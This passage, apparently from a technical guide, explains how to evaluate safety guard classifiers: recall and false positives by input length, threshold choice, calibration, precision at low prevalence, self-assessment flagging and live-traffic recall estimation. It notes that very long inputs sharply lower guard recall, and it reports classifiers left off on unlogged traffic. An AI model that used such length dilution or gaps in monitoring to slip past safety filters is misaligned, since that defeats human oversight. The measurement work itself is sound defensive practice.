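where p is the measured rate, n the number of items and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. For 125 catches out of 139, it runs from 83.8% to 93.9%.

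Here are the main entries for strict Qwen3Guard, filled in from Chen and colleagues' published results. Each passage appeared in two kinds of filler, so it counts only once in the margins of error. With 1,100 harmful and 800 harmless passages at each length, the simple formula is accurate enough.

| Length in words | Harmful recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.9% ± 1.9 | 15.3% ± 2.5 |
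| 1,024 | 84.6% ± 2.1 | 16.0% ± 2.5 |
| 4,096 | 80.0% ± 2.4 | 13.7% ± 2.4 |
| 16,384 | 62.8% ± 2.9 | 8.7% ± 2.0 |
| 32,768 | 33.5% ± 2.8 | 4.8% ± 1.5 |

Recall is worst at the longest length, but the false-positive rate is worst at 1,024 words, so the worst condition can differ between the two measures. There were no invalid outputs at 32,768 words. The entry for inputs cut short would be blank. That entry matters because the software may have cut the end off the longest inputs, which an operator could fix by splitting them.

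Reporting the worst condition is useful because nobody knows exactly what an operator's traffic will look like. Overall recall on any mix of the tested conditions can't fall below the lowest recall among them. But the lowest of many noisy measurements usually understates the true recall in that condition. If a classifier's true recall were 90% in all 43 conditions, and each condition had its own 139 harmful passages, the lowest measured recall would typically be about 84%. A tester should therefore rerun the worst condition on new passages and report both results.

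Invalid outputs need to be reported separately because their effect depends on how the operator's software handles them. NemotronGuard V3 produced them for 36.0% of 32,768-word inputs. The table is based on the assumption that they were equally common on harmful and harmless inputs.

| Treatment of invalid outputs | Harmful recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Let the input through | 16.9% | 9.9% |
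| Block the input | 52.9% | 45.9% |
| Count every one as an error, as Chen and colleagues did | 16.9% | 45.9% |

Counting them all as errors is a reasonable penalty in a ranking, but no operator would get that pair of results.

### One threshold, fixed beforehand

Suppose a classifier's scores for harmless and harmful texts each follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. On short inputs, harmless texts average 0 and harmful texts average 3. On long inputs, every score falls by 1.5. The tester sets the threshold at 1.645, which gives a false-positive rate of 5% on short inputs.

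| Inputs | Threshold | Harmful recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 1.645 | 91.2% | 5.0% |
| Long, same threshold | 1.645 | 44.2% | 0.1% |
| Long, retuned threshold | 0.145 | 91.2% | 5.0% |

A tester who retunes the threshold for each condition would report that length makes no difference, even though the classifier would miss more than half of the harmful long inputs when deployed with a single threshold.

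Retuning the threshold on the test data also tends to inflate the results, because the new threshold is partly fitted to chance features of the 139 test passages. And it assumes knowledge that an operator won't have. In Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out tests, the best threshold varied widely between held-out datasets, and an operator would have had no way to know which value to use on a new source.

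Separate thresholds for different conditions are fair if the software can recognise which condition applies and the tester sets the thresholds on data not used in the test. Software can easily recognise an input's length and can usually recognise its language, but it can't recognise "text from a source nobody has seen before". A classifier with one threshold for short inputs and another for long ones is a different system from a classifier with a single threshold, and the form should describe it that way.

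The result with a retuned threshold is still worth reporting as a diagnosis, clearly labelled and next to the result with the fixed threshold. In the example, it shows that long inputs need only a new threshold, not a better classifier.

### Weighting recall by traffic

An operator who wants a single figure can calculate it from the separate ones:

traffic-weighted recall = Σ_c w_c × R_c

where R_c is recall in condition c and w_c is the share of the operator's harmful inputs that fall into that condition. The shares add up to 1. The table applies this to strict Qwen3Guard, with two invented mixes of harmful traffic.

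| Length in words | Harmful recall | Mostly short traffic | Mostly long traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 87.9% | 50% | 10% |
| 1,024 | 84.6% | 20% | 15% |
| 4,096 | 80.0% | 15% | 25% |
| 16,384 | 62.8% | 10% | 30% |
| 32,768 | 33.5% | 5% | 20% |
| Weighted recall | | 80.8% | 67.0% |

The same guard model misses 19% of harmful inputs for an operator with mostly short traffic and 33% for one with mostly long traffic. In the mostly short traffic, the longest inputs make up only 5% of harmful inputs but about 17% of the misses. In the mostly long traffic, they make up about 40% of the misses.

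The false-positive rate depends on the mix of harmless traffic, which may be quite different from the mix of harmful traffic. If the harmless inputs had the same mix of lengths as the harmful ones, Qwen3Guard's false-positive rate would be 14.0% for the first operator and 10.9% for the second.

The weights for recall are harder to find, because operators mostly know about the harmful inputs that their classifier has caught. With the mostly long traffic, inputs of 32,768 words make up 20% of the harmful total but only 10% of the ones that Qwen3Guard flags. An operator who used the flagged inputs as weights would estimate recall at 72.4% instead of 67.0%. Dividing the number of confirmed catches in each condition by the recall measured there corrects this:

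w_c ∝ confirmed catches in condition c / R_c

The correction works only if recall on the test passages is close to recall on real harmful inputs in the same condition. It also fails if the classifier catches nothing in some condition, since the operator then has no catches to scale up.

### Precision and prevalence

Precision falls as harmful inputs become rarer, and a short formula gives the size of the drop. If the prevalence is π,

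precision = πR / (πR + (1 − π)F)

A classifier with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 5% would have these results:

| Share of inputs that are harmful | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 94.7% | 92.3% |
| 1 in 10 | 66.7% | 76.6% |
| 1 in 100 | 15.4% | 26.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1.8% | 3.5% |

If one in 1,000 requests is harmful, a service with a million requests a day gets 1,000 harmful ones. The classifier catches 900 of them and also flags 49,950 harmless requests. For half of its flags to be correct, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.09%. Raising recall to 100% would only increase precision from 1.8% to 2.0%.

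The form therefore requires recall and the false-positive rate, which don't change with prevalence as long as the texts within each class stay the same. Operators can then put their own prevalence into the formula. Many harmless benchmark items are chosen to look alarming, so the false-positive rate on everyday traffic may be much lower.

### Calibration

Some operators use the score itself, for example to send uncertain cases to a human reviewer. They need a well-calibrated classifier, meaning that about 90% of the verdicts it gives with 90% confidence are right.

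Liu, Huang and colleagues, in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, tested this for nine guard models on 12 public benchmarks. The models include three versions of Llama Guard, along with WildGuard and MD-Judge, a guard model for replies. The researchers recovered a confidence from the logits of the answer words, sorted the verdicts into bins by confidence, and calculated the expected calibration error (ECE):

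ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) × |accuracy in bin m − average confidence in bin m|

where |B_m| is the number of verdicts in bin m and N the total. Suppose a model gives 80 verdicts with an average confidence of 98%, of which 70 are right, and 20 with an average confidence of 70%, of which 12 are right. The gaps are 10.5 and 10 points, so the ECE is 10.4%.

WildGuard had the lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) on prompts, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on replies, at 11.4%. Liu and colleagues note that researchers usually consider an ECE above 10% poor. On one set of prompts, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with 90% to 100% confidence, which was higher than their accuracy justified.

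The averages conceal large differences between benchmarks:

| Guard model | SimpleSafetyTests | XSTest | Aegis | OpenAI Moderation | Average over seven prompt sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 4.4% | 5.0% | 12.0% | 33.8% | 14.4% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 7.6% | 13.9% | 33.4% | 13.9% | 16.1% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 26.5% | 12.2% | 34.7% | 13.7% | 22.9% |

Part of the variation probably comes from the benchmarks defining "harmful" differently. A guard model that confidently applies its own policy will look overconfident wherever the benchmark's policy differs.

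A high F1 doesn't guarantee good calibration either. On a set of jailbreak prompts, WildGuard had an F1 of 92.8% but an ECE of 34.9%. That F1 means at least 86.6% of the verdicts were right, so overconfidence can account for at most 13.4 points of the ECE. If both figures are correct, WildGuard must have assigned far too little confidence to many verdicts that were right.

Liu and colleagues tried several corrections that need no retraining. Temperature scaling, which worked better for replies, divides the logits by a number T fitted on labelled examples. If the margin between "unsafe" and "safe" is 3, the score is 0.95 at T = 1 and 0.82 at T = 2. This makes the model less confident but never changes which text scores higher. No score crosses 0.5 either, so a harmful text that the model classified as safe is still classified as safe. Contextual calibration worked well for prompts and needs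 no labelled examples. It estimates how strongly the model favours one answer when the input has no meaningful content, then subtracts that bias, which can change verdicts.

Neither correction accounts for a change in prevalence. If a score of 0.9 means a 90% chance of harm on a test set where half the inputs are harmful, that score multiplies the odds of harm by nine. In traffic where one input in 1,000 is harmful, the odds go from 1 in 999 to 9 in 999, so the same score means a chance of about 0.9%. If an operator uses scores as probabilities, the form should therefore also give the ECE for each condition and the prevalence at which the tester measured it.

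### Two examples from deployment

In Anthropic's self-assessment, unlike the usual arrangement, the model that had the conversation also classifies it. After each reply, the system adds a short instruction, and Claude states whether the request may be harmful, what kind of harm it involves, how urgently a person should review it and whether Claude refused. *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment* (Zhang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that on Claude Fable 5, this method flags 78% of the conversations that a stronger prompted classifier flags, and 94% of the high-priority ones, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

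The 78% measures agreement with a stronger classifier, which has its own misses and false alarms, so it should not be read as recall. Suppose there are 1,000 harmful conversations and the stronger classifier flags 900 of them, with no false alarms. Self-assessment flags 78% of those 900, or 702. It may also catch anywhere from none to all of the 100 that the stronger classifier missed, so its true recall is between 70.2% and 80.2%. If both classifiers miss the same kinds of conversation, true recall is near the lower end. False alarms by the stronger classifier would widen the range, since self-assessment may be correct in not flagging those conversations.

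Anthropic's wording makes the comparison clear, and the 78% figure is far more useful with the 1% false-positive rate stated next to it. If one conversation in 1,000 were harmful and the 78% were true recall, about 7% of flags would be correct, which is too few for automatic blocking but can be enough to decide what to review first. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 (2026), in *每条聊天记录都要秘密过审*, reports that Anthropic uses the flags this way, grouping them by organisation each day and passing accounts with repeated serious flags to its safety team. It also reports that this adds less than 2% extra computation. In a test of four model sizes at the same 1% false-positive rate, recall rose from about 16% for the smallest model to 96% for the largest, so a result for one model can't be assumed to hold for another.

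OpenAI (2026) published a model card for a classifier that detects images of child sexual abuse. Its layout would also suit a text classifier. The card has separate sections for offline evaluation on a fixed labelled dataset, online evaluation on images from use, and tests by outside partners. It also explains separately how to interpret precision in the online results.

Recall is easy to calculate offline, where the true labels are available. The most reliable online result is a comparison between classifiers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports OpenAI's estimate that its new classifier would flag 48% fewer user-uploaded images than its existing tool while finding about the same number of abusive ones. The company also said that flagged images were about twice as likely to contain abuse. This follows from the first result, because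 finding the same number of abusive images with 52% as many flags makes precision about 1.9 times as high (1 / 0.52). Neither figure gives recall, because both tools could be missing the same abusive images.

The partners' results also measure different things, so averaging the three figures would be meaningless. One company's reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as previously unknown abuse images, which is precision. Another found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations, which is recall for one type of image. A third said that one in four flagged cases led to a ban, a rate that also depends on the company's rules for banning users.

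The card also clearly shows how a pooled score can hide a failure. Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety*, point out that the main signal caught about 61.3% of abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups. If the first group made up a tenth of the images and recall on the rest were 87%, pooled recall would be 84.4%, which would not reveal the gap. Rodriguez and colleagues add that developers may avoid publishing such figures for fear of criticism or liability. Other makers of these classifiers publish no model cards, so readers cannot tell whether their classifiers do any better.

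### Measuring recall in live traffic

A system can easily count invalid outputs, truncated inputs, tokens processed and flags in unlabeled live traffic. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that its system refused 0.05% of production traffic and used a fortieth of the compute of an earlier version. Because almost all traffic is harmless, the false-positive rate is at most about 0.05%. But the refusal rate doesn't measure recall, since a system that refused nothing would have an even lower one.

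Reviewing a sample of the flagged inputs is enough to estimate precision. Estimating recall also requires knowing how many harmful inputs the classifier missed, and those are scattered among all the inputs it passed. For the service with a million requests a day, 1,000 of them harmful, a classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false-positive rate passes 949,150 requests a day. Only 100 of those, about one in 9,500, are harmful.

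An operator can estimate the misses by labelling a random sample of unflagged inputs:

estimated misses = U × k / m

where U is the number of unflagged inputs, m the number sampled and k the number of harmful ones in the sample. Someone who reads 10,000 unflagged requests should expect to find about one harmful one. If they find exactly one, the plausible number of misses runs from about 2 to about 530, and recall could be anywhere from 63% to nearly 100%.

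Sampling more heavily where misses are likely makes better use of the labels. The operator divides the unflagged inputs into groups by length, language, format or score, estimates the misses in each group and adds them up. Suppose 50 of the 100 misses are among 10,000 very long inputs. Labelling 5,000 of these would find about 25 misses and give an estimate of 50 for the group, give or take 14. The other 5,000 labels, spread over the remaining 939,150 inputs, would probably find none, but there could still be about 560 misses among those inputs. This kind of sampling therefore measures a known weakness well but can't rule out others that the operator doesn't know about.

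Grouping inputs by score alone would be risky. It works if most missed inputs score just below the threshold, but dilution can push a long harmful input's score far below it. The stress test results are a better guide to which groups to sample.

A stronger classifier can screen a much larger sample, with people reading only what it flags. This makes the search practical and limits how many private conversations people read. But unless people also check some of the inputs that both classifiers passed, the result measures only agreement with the stronger classifier, as with self-assessment.

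User complaints can also be used to check recall. If complaints identify 50 harmful conversations and the classifier had flagged 40 of them, its recall on those 50 is 80%. But complaints tend to be about harm that someone noticed, so they are unlikely to uncover cases where a user asked for dangerous instructions and was happy with the answer.

These estimates cover only inputs that the classifier processed, so an operator's report on live performance should also give the share of traffic that the classifier checked. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that from May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's blocking classifiers for biological weapons did not run on traffic from its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. Recall on that traffic was zero, however good the classifiers were,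 and the setting that disabled them had also switched off logging.
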